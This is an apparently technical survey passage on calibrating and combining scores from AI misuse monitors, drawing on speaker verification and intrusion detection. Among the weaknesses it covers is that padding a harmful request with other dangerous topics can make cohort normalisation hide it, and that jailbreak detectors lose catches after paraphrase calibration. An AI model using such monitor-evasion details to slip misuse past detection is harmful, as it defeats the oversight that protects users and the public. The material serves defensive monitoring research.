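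Those comparisons drew the reference and test items from one pool, so they were exchangeable by design. When Khazem took the reference items from some product categories and the test items from others, the rate ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times its level. COVE also controls only the average rate across reference sets, and in the median setting the rate exceeded the level for 46% of individual sets.

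A misuse monitor scores single messages, so it cannot gain resolution from pairs, but its reference messages can also be related. If 50 of 10,000 benign messages come from one customer's template and all score high, they can fill the top 0.5%, and a cut-off at 0.1% then depends on that customer. Taking one message per user avoids this, but it shrinks the reference set, and the FPR then describes a message from a random user rather than a random message.

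The more familiar danger is a change in the source of the messages. The Anthropic classifiers, for example, had very different FPRs on two sets of chemistry questions. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector, Persist-3, that computes conformal p-values separately for each source. Its sliding window ensures that observations from before a change of source stop affecting decisions after a fixed number of steps, but it does not make the p-values valid for the new source.

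### A fixed reference or the current batch

Some systems rank each item against the others that arrived with it. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, do this in a fuzzer, a program that searches for inputs on which another system fails. The fuzzer computes up to five risk signals on unrelated scales for each of the $m$ candidate inputs in its current pool. It converts each signal to a rank between 0 and 1:

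$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{number of candidates in the pool that score lower than candidate } i}{m-1}$$

The fuzzer then takes a weighted sum of the ranks and keeps the eight best candidates for the next round. Ranking within the pool suits this task because the fuzzer has to select the best available candidates, even if none is very good.

A misuse monitor must be able to raise no alerts when nothing in a batch warrants one. Flagging the top 0.1% of each hour's messages sets a fixed alert quota, which gives the example service about 42 alerts in an average hour whether or not there is any misuse. A message's rank also depends on the other messages in its batch. In an average hour, about 56 benign messages score at least as high as X on the probe, which puts X in the top 0.14%. If an attack campaign adds 2,200 messages that all score higher, X drops to the top 5.1%, but its p-value against a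 fixed benign reference stays the same.

### Small reference sets and tied scores

The smallest p-value that $n$ reference messages can produce is $1/(n+1)$. With 200 messages, this is about 0.5%, so no message can raise an alert if the service sets its cut-off at 0.05%. That cut-off needs at least 1,999 reference messages, and with exactly 1,999, only a score above all of them raises an alert. Dropping the added 1 from the formula does not help, because every score above the highest of the 200 reference scores would then get a p-value of zero, and about 5,000 benign messages a day would score that high.

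All scores above the highest reference score get the same p-value, so a message that scores just above it ties with one that scores far above it. The raw score can break ties within one detector but not between detectors, because their raw scores are on different scales.

Coarse scores cause ties at any sample size. The judge J has only ten possible ratings. Suppose 0.15% of benign messages get a 9 or a 10, and 0.02% get a 10. A cut-off at 9 gives about 1,500 false alerts a day and a cut-off at 10 gives about 200, so no cut-off gives 1,000. Requiring $p \leq 0.1\%$ keeps the guarantee, but the judge then uses only a fifth of its allowance. The service could reach 0.1% exactly by flagging every 10 and a random 62% of the 9s, but chance would then decide which of two equally suspicious messages a reviewer sees. Averaging several ratings per message, as Pramod and colleagues did with one of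 their models, gives a finer scale but takes more computation.

Percentiles also compress the top of the scale, where differences between scores matter most. The 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles look almost identical, but at the example service 1,000 benign messages a day reach the first and 100 reach the second. Averaging percentiles across detectors hides this difference. A message at the 99.999th percentile on one detector and the 50th on two others averages 66.7, which ranks it below a message at the 80th on all three. Yet one benign message in five reaches the 80th percentile on any given detector, and only one in 100,000 reaches the 99.999th.

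Taking the logarithm of the p-value restores the distances in the tail:

$$u = -\log_{10} p$$

Each extra unit means the score is ten times rarer among benign messages, and a cut-off of 3 gives an FPR of 0.1% on every detector. With the exact benign p-values from the example, X gets 2.87 on the probe, 1.92 on the guard model and 2.40 on the judge. The first message in the previous paragraph now averages 1.87 and the second 0.70, which reverses their order.

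Taking the logarithm adds no information, so the size of the reference set still limits the highest possible score. A detector with 500 reference messages can score at most 2.70, while one with 100,000 can reach 5.00. If the two share a queue, the second detector's alerts will fill the top of it because that detector has more reference data. Using the same benign messages as the reference set for every detector avoids this.

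### Percentiles in an intrusion detector

*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares percentiles with the previous section's rescalings on a real detection problem. The paper's system, ProvFusion, searches a computer's audit logs for signs of intruders. It turns the logs into a graph whose nodes are processes, files and network connections, then gives each node three anomaly scores based on its attributes (such as a file path or command line), its structural role in the graph, and how plausible its interactions are.

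ProvFusion converts each of a node's three scores to a percentile of the benign scores from a validation day. It then applies seven rules to the three percentiles. Three rules use one percentile each, two combine the highest two, and two combine all three. In each pair, one rule is a plain sum and the other gives more weight to higher percentiles. Each rule's threshold is the highest value that any benign validation node reached, and the system raises an alert if at least four of the seven rules fire.

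On six datasets from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, ProvFusion detected an average of 24.8 malicious nodes per dataset with 6.2 false positives. Velox, the strongest rival by the paper's ranking measure, detected 7.2 with 136.5 false positives. Yang and colleagues also ran the whole system with three other rescaling methods instead of percentiles. The second group of results comes from three computers in another DARPA dataset, OpTC.

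| Rescaling | Attacks found, six datasets | Malicious nodes found | False positives | Attacks found, OpTC | False positives, OpTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 13 of 14 | 149 | 37 | 3 of 3 | 39 |
| Min-max | 8 of 14 | 110 | 2,378 | 2 of 3 | 25 |
| Z-score | 5 of 14 | 18 | 27 | 0 of 3 | 19 |
| Robust scaling | 1 of 14 | 6 | 144 | 2 of 3 | 144 |

An attack counts as found if the system flags at least one of its nodes, so the system can find 13 of 14 attacks and still miss most of the malicious nodes. It flagged 149 of the 491 malicious nodes, or about 30%.

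The failures are what one would expect from heavy tails and outliers. Min-max scaling reduced a score at the 98th percentile to 0.2, while z-scores and robust scaling produced values above 1,000. The choice of rescaling should not affect the three single-score rules, because their threshold is the highest benign score and all four methods preserve the order of the scores up to that point. The gap must therefore come from the rules that combine scores, where one badly scaled score can dominate the sum or add almost nothing to it.

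ProvFusion also shows the limits of percentiles. In a sample of its alerts, raw scores from 0.84 to 4.37 on one view all become percentiles that round to 1.00. In the one attack it missed, a node scored 0.983, 0.984 and 0.988 on the three views, but its combined score was just below the threshold. Because the threshold is set at the highest benign value, the number of false positives also depends heavily on the validation day. When Yang and colleagues rotated that day on one dataset, the system found all three attacks every time, but false positives ranged from 2 to 14.

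This is the most direct evidence for percentiles among the studies discussed so far, because only the rescaling changed. However, it comes from a single system, whose designers chose percentiles before they tested the alternatives.

### Dividing by a high benign quantile

One repair for the squeezed tail keeps the raw scores and uses the benign data only to set their unit. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, inspect photographs of manufactured products for defects. Five detectors score each image, four by its appearance and one by counting parts. The researchers divide each detector's score by the 99th percentile of its scores on normal images:

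$$\hat{s} = \frac{s}{Q_{0.99}}$$

They also call this step calibration, although it needs no defective examples. For every detector, a value of 1 now corresponds to the score that only 1% of normal images exceed. Scores above the highest reference score remain distinct, so the size of the reference set does not cap them.

The method also assumes that zero is a natural starting point for the scores and that the detectors' tails thin out at similar rates beyond the chosen quantile. The probe in the example violates the first assumption. The 99th percentile of its benign logits is about −0.51, and dividing by a negative number reverses the order of the messages. Applying the sigmoid before dividing makes the quantile 0.375 and gives X a value of 1.66.

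The other two detectors illustrate the second assumption. If the 99th percentile is 0.65 on the guard model and 6 on the judge, X gets 0.95 and 1.17, which is the right order. But the scaled score can be at most 1.54 on the guard model and 1.67 on the judge, while it can reach 2.67 on the probe. With a shared cut-off of 1.7, only the probe could ever raise an alert. The scale is reliable only near 1, so a service that wants an FPR of 0.1% per detector should divide by the 99.9th percentile, which takes a larger reference set to estimate.

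Li and colleagues combine the five rescaled scores with a p-norm, which falls between a sum and a maximum. On MVTec-LOCO, a benchmark with both surface damage and errors such as missing parts, this gave an average AUROC of 92.5%. A plain sum of the rescaled scores gave 90.6%, and two rank-based rules gave 89.0% and 89.7%. The rank-based rules both rescale and combine the scores differently from the p-norm method, so the gap cannot be attributed to the rescaling alone.

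Putting scores in a common unit does not make an unsuitable detector useful. On MVTec-AD, a benchmark with only surface and structural defects, two of the five detectors together reached 99.1%, but using all five, each with its own quantile, lowered the result to 78.4%.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

The other repair estimates p-values beyond the largest reference scores by fitting a curve to the tail. Extreme value theory supplies the curves. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level $v$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $k$. If $p_v$ is the share of benign messages that score above $v$, the estimated p-value of a higher score $s$ is

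$$p(s) = p_v\left(1 + k\,\frac{s-v}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}$$

The tail has an upper limit when $k$ is negative, is exponential when $k=0$, and is heavy when $k$ is positive. The service uses this formula only for scores above $v$ and estimates the rest of the distribution from the ranks.

Suppose the probe has 2,000 reference messages and the fit uses the top 5%, about 100 messages. Ranks alone could not give a p-value below 0.05%. The table shows the curve's p-values for X, whose logit is 0.5, and for a message with a logit of 2. The fits all have the correct average excess above $v$ and differ only in shape.

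| Shape $k$ | p-value at logit 0.5 | p-value at logit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.15% | 0.0038% |
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.018% |
| 0.1 | 0.23% | 0.039% |
| True value | 0.135% | 0.0032% |

For X, the choice of shape matters little, but at a logit of 2 the estimates differ by a factor of ten, and 100 tail messages determine $k$ only to within about ±0.1. A fitted tail is therefore fairly safe just past the data and increasingly speculative further out. It also assumes a smooth tail, so it can't be used for the judge's ten ratings and is doubtful for a guard model that gives many messages a probability close to 1.

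Biometrics researchers have used such curves to normalise scores, though often with different data from what a misuse monitor would have. *Score Normalization in Multimodal Systems* (Sharma, Das and Joshi, 2015) uses the generalised extreme value distribution, which describes the largest value in each of many blocks of data. The paper treats a person's score against their own stored record, called the genuine score, as the extreme value among the scores against everyone's records, and fits the curve to these genuine scores. The normalised score is the fitted curve's cumulative probability. A misuse monitor using this method would fit the curve to labelled misuse. An earlier method, the W-score, is closer to the monitor's situation. It fits a Weibull curve to the highest few impostor scores of each search, after leaving out the top score, which is assumed to be genuine.

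Sharma and colleagues compared their method with the W-score, z-scores, tanh scaling and several others on four sets of face, fingerprint and iris scores. Their method did best at identifying a person among many stored records, but tanh scaling did best at verifying a claimed identity. Verification is more like misuse monitoring because both compare one score with one threshold.

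## T-normalisation and comparison with a cohort

T-normalisation, or T-norm (the T stands for "test"), compares a detector's score for a message with the scores other detectors give the same message. The methods described so far use only the same detector's scores for other messages. Auckenthaler, Carey and Lloyd-Thomas (2000) introduced T-norm for speaker verification in *Score Normalization for Text-Independent Speaker Verification Systems*. A recording can get unusual scores for reasons unrelated to who is speaking. For example, a bad phone line may shift its scores against every voice model in the system.

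T-norm measures that shift by scoring the same recording against a *cohort* of other people's voice models. If $s(m,x)$ is the score of recording $x$ against the claimed speaker's model $m$, and $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the cohort models, then

$$T(m,x) = \frac{s(m,x)-\mu_x}{\sigma_x} \qquad \mu_x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(c_i,x) \qquad \sigma_x = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s(c_i,x)-\mu_x\right)^2}$$

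If the phone line adds 1.5 to all of the recording's scores, it also adds 1.5 to the cohort mean, and $T$ stays the same. A distortion that doubles every score doesn't change $T$ either.

### What T-norm and Z-norm hold fixed

T-norm scores one recording against many voice models and uses the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ of those scores to correct for an unusual recording. Z-norm corrects for an unusual model, using the mean $\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$ of that model's scores on many recordings.

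T-norm uses a separate mean and standard deviation for each message, so unlike Z-norm, it can change the order in which a single detector ranks messages. It can therefore raise or lower that detector's AUROC.

T-norm also takes more computation per message than Z-norm. A service can compute the Z-norm statistics in advance, but the T-norm statistics depend on the new message, so the system has to score it $N$ more times before it can decide. Nautsch, Patino and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Speaker Recognition with Cohort Score Normalisation*, note that speaker verification systems typically make many thousands of cohort comparisons to score one recording. The researchers wanted to compare encrypted recordings, where one comparison took 320 milliseconds and 10,000 would take about 50 minutes. They used a crude binary summary of each voice to pick the 50 to 400 most relevant cohort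 members, and made full comparisons only with those.

With a cohort of 100 detectors, the example service would need 100 million extra scores a day. Linear probes would add little compute, because they all read the same activations and each extra probe adds only one weighted sum per token. A cohort of judges would require 100 extra language-model calls for every message.

### ZT-norm, S-norm and adaptive S-norm

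Several methods combine the two corrections. ZT-norm applies them in sequence. It first puts every model, including those in the cohort, on its own Z-norm scale, and then applies T-norm to the results:

$$z(m,x) = \frac{s(m,x)-\mu_m}{\sigma_m} \qquad ZT(m,x) = \frac{z(m,x)-\operatorname{mean}_i z(c_i,x)}{\operatorname{sd}_i z(c_i,x)}$$

This requires a second cohort, made up of recordings, which the system scores in advance against every cohort model. S-norm, or symmetric normalisation, averages the two normalised scores instead:

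$$S(m,x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s(m,x)-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}+\frac{s(m,x)-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right)$$

Adaptive S-norm uses the S-norm formula but calculates each mean and standard deviation from only the $K$ highest cohort scores, often with $K$ between 100 and 500. This compares the claimed speaker with the people who sound most similar. *Towards Reduced False-Alarms Using Cohorts* (Karam, Campbell and Dehak, 2011) describes an early version. Its methods target very low false-positive rates and need a large, diverse set of impostors.

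Score normalisation gives modest gains on current speaker verification systems. *Pushing the Frontiers of Self-Distillation Prototypes Network* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an equal error rate of 1.63% on a standard test without normalisation, 1.37% with either Z-norm or T-norm, and 1.29% with adaptive S-norm. In *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (Li and Lee, 2026), adaptive S-norm reduced one network's equal error rate from 0.94% to 0.84% on the same test, but another's only from 0.90% to 0.89%. A measure that puts most of its weight on false acceptances got slightly worse for both networks on this test, but improved on two other tests.

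### How normal the cohort scores have to be

T-norm describes the cohort by its mean and standard deviation, so it handles heavy tails as poorly as Z-norm does. But its assumption is weaker, because the cohort scores only have to be normal within each recording. Suppose that impostor scores have a standard deviation of 1 on every recording, with a mean of 0 on the 90% of recordings that are clean and a mean of 3 on the 10% that are noisy. The pooled scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.35. If they were normal, a cut-off 3.09 standard deviations above the mean would give an FPR of 0.1%, but it gives 0.73%, almost entirely from the noisy recordings. With T-norm and a large cohort, clean and noisy recordings have the same score distribution, and a cut-off of 3.09 gives 0.1%.

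In *The Awe and Mystery of T-Norm*, Navrátil and Ramaswamy (2003) use this effect to explain why comparison with a cohort tends to reduce misses at low false-positive rates, which Auckenthaler and colleagues had already noticed. They prove that if impostor scores are normally distributed for each recording, T-norm makes the pooled impostor scores normally distributed. On recordings from a 2002 evaluation, T-norm moved the pooled impostor scores closer to a normal distribution for all four sizes of voice model they tried.

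It is less clear that the scores for each recording are normally distributed. Navrátil and Ramaswamy judged normality from a histogram averaged over many recordings, each with about 100 impostor scores, and averaging can hide irregularities in individual recordings. Nautsch and colleagues write that cohort scores are rarely normally distributed and give this as the reason for using the adaptive methods.

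Ranks avoid the assumption here too. *Beyond parametric score normalisation in biometric verification systems* (Štruc, Žganec-Gros and colleagues, 2014) converts a score to its rank among the cohort scores, then maps the rank to a fixed distribution. This worked better than the usual formulas in face verification, but it needs many more cohort scores, and for T-norm the system has to compute them at run time. The paper's compromise uses ranks for the Z-norm step, which can run in advance, and the usual formula for the T-norm step. This was more accurate than the standard two-step method and just as fast at run time.

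In *A Unified Framework for Score Normalization Techniques*, Mariéthoz and Bengio (2005) show another limitation of T-norm. They derive a close equivalent of it by comparing two normal distributions of equal spread, one for impostors and one for the genuine speaker, but they have to centre the genuine speaker's distribution on each incoming score. T-norm therefore uses no information about what genuine scores look like. A high value means that the score is far from the cohort's scores, not that it is typical of the claimed speaker.

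### When the cohort does not match

The cohort also has to resemble the impostors the system will encounter. Matějka, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Score Normalization in Multilingual Speaker Recognition*, tested this on Tagalog and Cantonese recordings from a 2016 evaluation. The languages and phone channels were new to their system. The unmatched cohort came from earlier evaluations, mostly in other languages, while the matched cohort had the same languages and channel as the test. The table gives a detection cost that combines misses and false acceptances, so lower is better.

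| Normalisation | Unmatched cohort | Matched cohort | Both cohorts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Z-norm | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.866 |
| T-norm | 0.900 | 0.751 | 0.837 |
| ZT-norm | 0.981 | 0.803 | 0.827 |
| S-norm | 0.879 | 0.748 | 0.829 |
| Adaptive S-norm | 0.892 | 0.680 | 0.677 |

No method reduced the cost by more than 8% with the unmatched cohort, and ZT-norm increased it. With the matched cohort, adaptive S-norm reduced it by 29%. Adding the unmatched recordings to the matched ones worsened the results of the other methods but not those of adaptive S-norm, because adaptive S-norm selects the relevant cohort members itself. Across the tests, 68% of the recordings it selected were in the right language and 92% had a speaker of the right gender. On an English test that resembled the system's training data, cohorts in other languages could make the results worse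 than they were without normalisation.

Swart and Brümmer (2017) offer an explanation in *A Generative Model for Score Normalization in Speaker Recognition*. Suppose that a system's score correctly states how many times more probable the two recordings are if they come from the same speaker than if they come from different speakers. The cohort then adds nothing:

$$P(\text{same speaker} \mid s) = P(\text{same speaker} \mid s,\ \text{all cohort scores})$$

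The equation fails if the system uses approximations, fits the data poorly, had too little training data or meets new conditions. Cohort scores are then useful because they show how the system behaves on the new data. Results from the US speaker-recognition evaluations are consistent with this account. According to Matějka and colleagues, the best systems in 2010 and 2012 used no score normalisation, because the tests were in English and matching training data was plentiful. In 2016, when the tests used new languages, the best results depended on normalisation.

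*Using the Enrollment Gallery as Evidence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found both a gain and a loss from the same cohort. The study concerned speaker tagging, in which a system labels each segment of a recorded meeting with the name of a registered speaker or rejects it as a stranger's. The first dataset consists of 84 in-house meetings in Korean with 53 registered speakers. The second is synthetic, assembled from audiobook recordings, and has 150 registered speakers. The researchers used 2,170 short clips of other people as the cohort and measured the share of registered speakers' segments that the system labelled correctly when it accepted 1% of strangers' segments.

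On the in-house meetings, this share rose from 81.6% to about 85.3% with Z-norm, T-norm or S-norm, and to 82.8% with adaptive S-norm. On the synthetic recordings, it fell from 87.9% to between 80% and 83%, depending on the method. Heo and colleagues explain that the audiobook recordings sound nearly uniform, so there is little for normalisation to correct, and that the cohort clips sound very different from them, so normalisation added more noise than benefit. The researchers chose a new threshold after each normalisation, so these figures measure how well the scores separate registered speakers from strangers, but not whether an old threshold would still have worked.

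They also tried using the other registered speakers as the cohort, which requires no outside data. In-house accuracy dropped to between 42% and 48% with Z-norm, T-norm and S-norm. Many speakers had registered in the same meeting, so their recordings resembled each other because they shared a room and a microphone. With Z-norm, these speakers got a high cohort mean, and subtracting it pushed their genuine segments in other meetings below the threshold. False alarms were concentrated on speakers who had registered separately. This cohort was not unusually harmful on the synthetic recordings, where no group of speakers had a distinctive sound.

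### Topic detectors as a cohort

No published jailbreak detector appears to use T-norm by name, so its use in misuse monitoring is an analogy. It does not suit the probe P, the guard model G and the judge J in the running example. The cohort should be models that score low when the alarm is justified, but these three detectors all look for the same thing. Their z-scores on message X are 3.0, 4.83 and 4.33. With G and J as the cohort, the mean is 4.58, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the probe's T-score is −6.3. Stronger responses from the other two detectors therefore make the message look less suspicious.

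T-norm makes more sense when each detector has its own topic. Suppose that the service runs five probes, for biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, weapons and fraud, and has already converted their scores to z-scores so that they share one scale. Messages A and B both score 4.0 on biology:

| Message | Biology | Chemistry | Cyberattacks | Weapons | Fraud | Mean of the other four | T-score for biology |
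|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The standard deviation of the other four scores is 0.354 for both messages, so the T-scores are $(4.0-1.0)/0.354 \approx 8.5$ for A and $(4.0-3.5)/0.354 \approx 1.4$ for B. At a cut-off of 3.09, both messages would raise an alert on z-scores alone, but only A would with T-norm. S-norm narrows the gap, giving 6.2 for A and 2.7 for B, but B stays below the cut-off.

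This result is right if B is a harmless homework question whose odd format, such as an unusual encoding, raises every probe's score. But B could instead be a request for help with a plan that involves a pathogen, a device to spread it, a break-in to a building's control system, and stolen payment cards, in which case the result is wrong. The five scores are the same either way, so no formula that uses only these scores can distinguish the two cases.

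The analogy with speaker verification is weakest here because a message can be dangerous in several ways at once. A recording in a verification test normally has one speaker, so high scores against many voice models point to a problem with the recording. An attacker could add passages on other dangerous topics to raise the cohort mean and make a message like A look like B. Jailbreak wording could have a similar effect unintentionally. If it raises the scores on every topic, T-norm removes evidence of misuse.

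Related topics cause trouble for the same reason as speakers who registered in the same meeting. Biology and chemistry share vocabulary, so a dangerous biology request will probably also raise the chemistry score. The biology probe would then get lower T-scores than a fraud probe, whose topic has less in common with the others. Adaptive selection would make this worse because it picks the topics on which the message scores highest. With only the two highest cohort scores, A rises to 11.0 and B falls to 1.0.

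Four cohort members are also too few to estimate a standard deviation. If A's weapons score were 1.0 instead of 1.5, A's T-score would rise from 8.5 to 14.4. A cut-off of 3.09 is meant to give an FPR of 0.1% per probe, but with a cohort of four it would give about 4.8%, even if all five scores on benign messages were independent and normally distributed. The rate falls to about 0.3% with 30 cohort members and 0.14% with 100. Using ranks instead would not help, because the lowest p-value a cohort of four can produce is 20%.

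Probes for harmless topics, such as cooking, sport and gardening, might make a better cohort. Odd formatting would probably raise their scores too, but a message about several kinds of attack would not. Linear probes need so little compute that a service could run 100 of them. None of the speaker studies tests anything similar, so the service would have to check on its own traffic that the harmless-topic probes respond to formatting in the same way as the misuse probes.

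The cohort mean can also be kept as separate evidence. Li and Lee give a logistic regression the adaptive S-norm score, the cohort means, the recording lengths and a measure of the quality of each voice representation. For one network, this reduced the equal error rate from 0.84% to 0.77%. In a misuse monitor, the regression could learn how suspicious it is for a message to score high on every topic, but it would need labelled examples of misuse.

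### Ranking a prompt among its paraphrases

In jailbreak detection, the published method closest to T-norm is in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026), which also builds a separate comparison group for each input. It keeps the detector fixed and ranks a prompt's score among the scores of its paraphrases. If the wording does not affect the detector's scores, a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, and the rank gives a valid p-value.

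The audit covered the classifiers Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. It started from 150 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases of these prompts. These rates are probably much higher than a service would see, because ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline prompts. The p-values were far from evenly distributed, so wording did affect the scores.

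Punjabi's correction, *Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration*, sets a separate threshold for each prompt and controls the FPR exactly if exchangeability holds. With it, the classifiers flagged 11% to 23% of benign content, up to 7.7 times less than before. Even the lowest of these rates is above the original 5%, so the correction probably did not reduce false alarms for every classifier.

The correction also sharply reduced the share of harmful requests in the JailbreakBench collection that the classifiers caught, from between 36% and 100% to between 10% and 42%. Four of the five caught only 10% to 14%, which is no better than the rate at which the corrected classifiers flagged benign content. This resembles the problem with message B. If the paraphrases of a harmful request are also harmful, they score high too, and the original does not stand out.

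Llama Guard 4 was the exception at 42%, and Llama Guard 3 and the related classifier NemoGuard followed the same pattern. Punjabi therefore also proposes using the correction to test whether a classifier has learned to ignore differences in wording. It seems better suited to that than to live monitoring, where the service would have to generate and score paraphrases of every message and, even with the best of the five classifiers, would still miss more than half of the jailbreaks.

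## Turning scores into probabilities and likelihood ratios

With labelled examples of misuse, a service can estimate how likely a message is to be misuse, as well as how unusual its score is. For message X, it can count how many of the labelled messages with similar scores were misuse. Probability calibration extends this estimate to every possible score.

A p-value alone can mislead. Suppose that 0.05% of benign messages, mostly encoded files and lists of serial numbers, score in a narrow band at the top of a perplexity filter's range, but only 0.01% of misuse messages do. A message in that band has a tiny p-value, yet scores in the band are five times as common among benign messages as among misuse messages.

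### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* compares the two groups directly. For a score $s$ it is

$$LR(s) = \frac{\text{share of misuse messages that score close to } s}{\text{share of benign messages that score close to } s}$$

The ratio does not depend on how common misuse is. To get a probability, the service has to combine it with the base rate $\pi$. This is easiest with odds, which are a probability divided by its complement:

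$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{misuse}\mid s)}{P(\text{benign}\mid s)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = LR(s)\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}}_{\text{prior odds}}$$

Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a study of threat scores in cybersecurity, solve this for the probability:

$$P(\text{misuse}\mid s) = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1}{LR(s)}\cdot\dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}}$$

The table applies the formula to message X, using invented shares for the narrow band around its score on each detector. The prior odds at the example service are 1 to 9,999.

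| Detector | Misuse in the band | Benign messages in the band | Likelihood ratio | Misuse a day in the band | Benign a day in the band | Probability of misuse | Same, if half of all messages were misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe P | 2% | 0.05% | 40 | 2 | about 500 | 0.4% | 98% |
| Guard model G | 4% | 0.4% | 10 | 4 | about 4,000 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Judge J | 5% | 0.2% | 25 | 5 | about 2,000 | 0.25% | 96% |

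The guard model's output for X was 0.62, about 600 times the actual probability of 0.1%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, 0.62 would be too low, because 91% of the messages in that score band would be misuse. The three probabilities for X do not contradict each other, since each uses only one of the scores. Multiplying the three likelihood ratios would combine the evidence from all three scores, but only if the scores are independent within each class.

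Speaker recognition researchers adopted likelihood ratios because developers often do not know the base rate where their system will run. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the field's main evaluations, noted that its cost measure used only the order of the scores, but that scores could serve any application if they were actual probability estimates. For its 2006 evaluation, NIST invited participants to submit likelihood ratios. By 2012 it required them and had dropped yes-or-no decisions, according to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013).

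### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling

Counting messages in narrow bands requires many labels, because every band needs its own examples of misuse. The usual methods need fewer because they make an assumption about how the probability changes with the score.

Platt scaling assumes an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$P(\text{misuse}\mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

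The service scores a set of labelled messages that the detector did not train on, then chooses $a$ and $b$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is logistic regression with the score as its only input. John Platt's 1999 version adds a correction for small samples. With $N_+$ misuse examples and $N_-$ benign ones, it replaces the labels 1 and 0 with $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$ and $1/(N_-+2)$. Without this correction, the fitted curve would become infinitely steep if every misuse example scored higher than every benign one.

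The curve is exactly right if misuse and benign scores are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If the probe's misuse scores have a mean of 2.4 and the same standard deviation as its benign scores, 1.5, then $a = 2.84$ and, at the service's base rate, $b = -6.93$. X, with its logit of 0.5, then has a probability of 0.4%, and a message needs a logit of about 2.4 to reach 50%.

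Yousef and colleagues show that calibration can give inaccurate probabilities when the curve has the wrong shape. They used 39,427 log records from a security company, 2,276 of them intrusions, in which an existing system had rated each alert's severity from 0 to 5. The ratings barely separated intrusions from normal records, with an AUROC of 0.53. After calibration, a record with the top rating had about a 5.8% chance of being an intrusion, the same as any other record. The researchers then simulated a better detector by changing every 5 on a normal record to 0. All the remaining 5s were intrusions, but the logistic curve gave them a probability of only 75%. Adding the squared score as a second input improved the fit.

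Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of misuse never falls as the score rises. The standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the labelled messages by score and gives each one a probability of 1 if it is misuse and 0 if it is benign. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the probabilities never fall. For example, if six messages in order of score have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are out of order and become 0.5 each, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

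The result is a step function, which can follow any rising shape but needs enough labels to support each step. In the small example, the top step gives a 100% probability of misuse based on two messages. All scores on one step get the same calibrated probability, so a threshold on that probability can't separate them.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter. It suits models that produce a probability, and it divides the model's log-odds $z$ by a temperature $T$:

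$$z = \log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} \qquad P_T(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. The service chooses the $T$ that best fits a labelled set. The method assumes that the model is overconfident or underconfident by the same factor at every score, and that cases it scores at 50% are positive half the time.

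This last assumption rules out temperature scaling as the only correction for a misuse monitor. The guard model's 0.62 corresponds to log-odds of 0.49. A temperature of 5 lowers the probability to 0.52, and even an infinite temperature would lower it only to 0.50, but the true figure is 0.001. Platt scaling can make this correction because $b$ shifts the whole curve.

Yousef and colleagues found that no method was best in all 480 of their simulated settings, which had 10 to 5,120 examples per class. With small samples, logistic regression, with or without Platt's correction, did best on average, followed by isotonic regression. With large samples, nearly all the methods gave similar results. They recommend Platt's version as the default because it rarely did badly.

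### Measuring how wrong the probabilities are

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. It sorts $N$ messages into $M$ bins by predicted probability. If bin $m$ has $n_m$ messages with an average prediction of $\bar p_m$, and a share $f_m$ of them are misuse, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|f_m-\bar p_m\right|$$

Studies of guard models usually apply the same formula to the model's confidence in its verdict. A message with a 3% probability of being unsafe then counts as a "safe" verdict with 97% confidence, and $f_m$ is the share of correct verdicts.

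ECE is a poor guide when misuse is rare. The guard model's average score on benign messages is 0.04, so its ECE on the service's traffic would be about 4%. This looks low because nearly all messages are benign and score close to zero, but the model's output for X is wrong by a factor of 600. A detector that gave every message a probability of 0.01%, the overall rate of misuse, would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for telling misuse from benign messages.

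The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p$ and the label $y$, which is 1 for misuse and 0 for benign messages. If a share $q$ of the messages that receive prediction $p$ are misuse, their average Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

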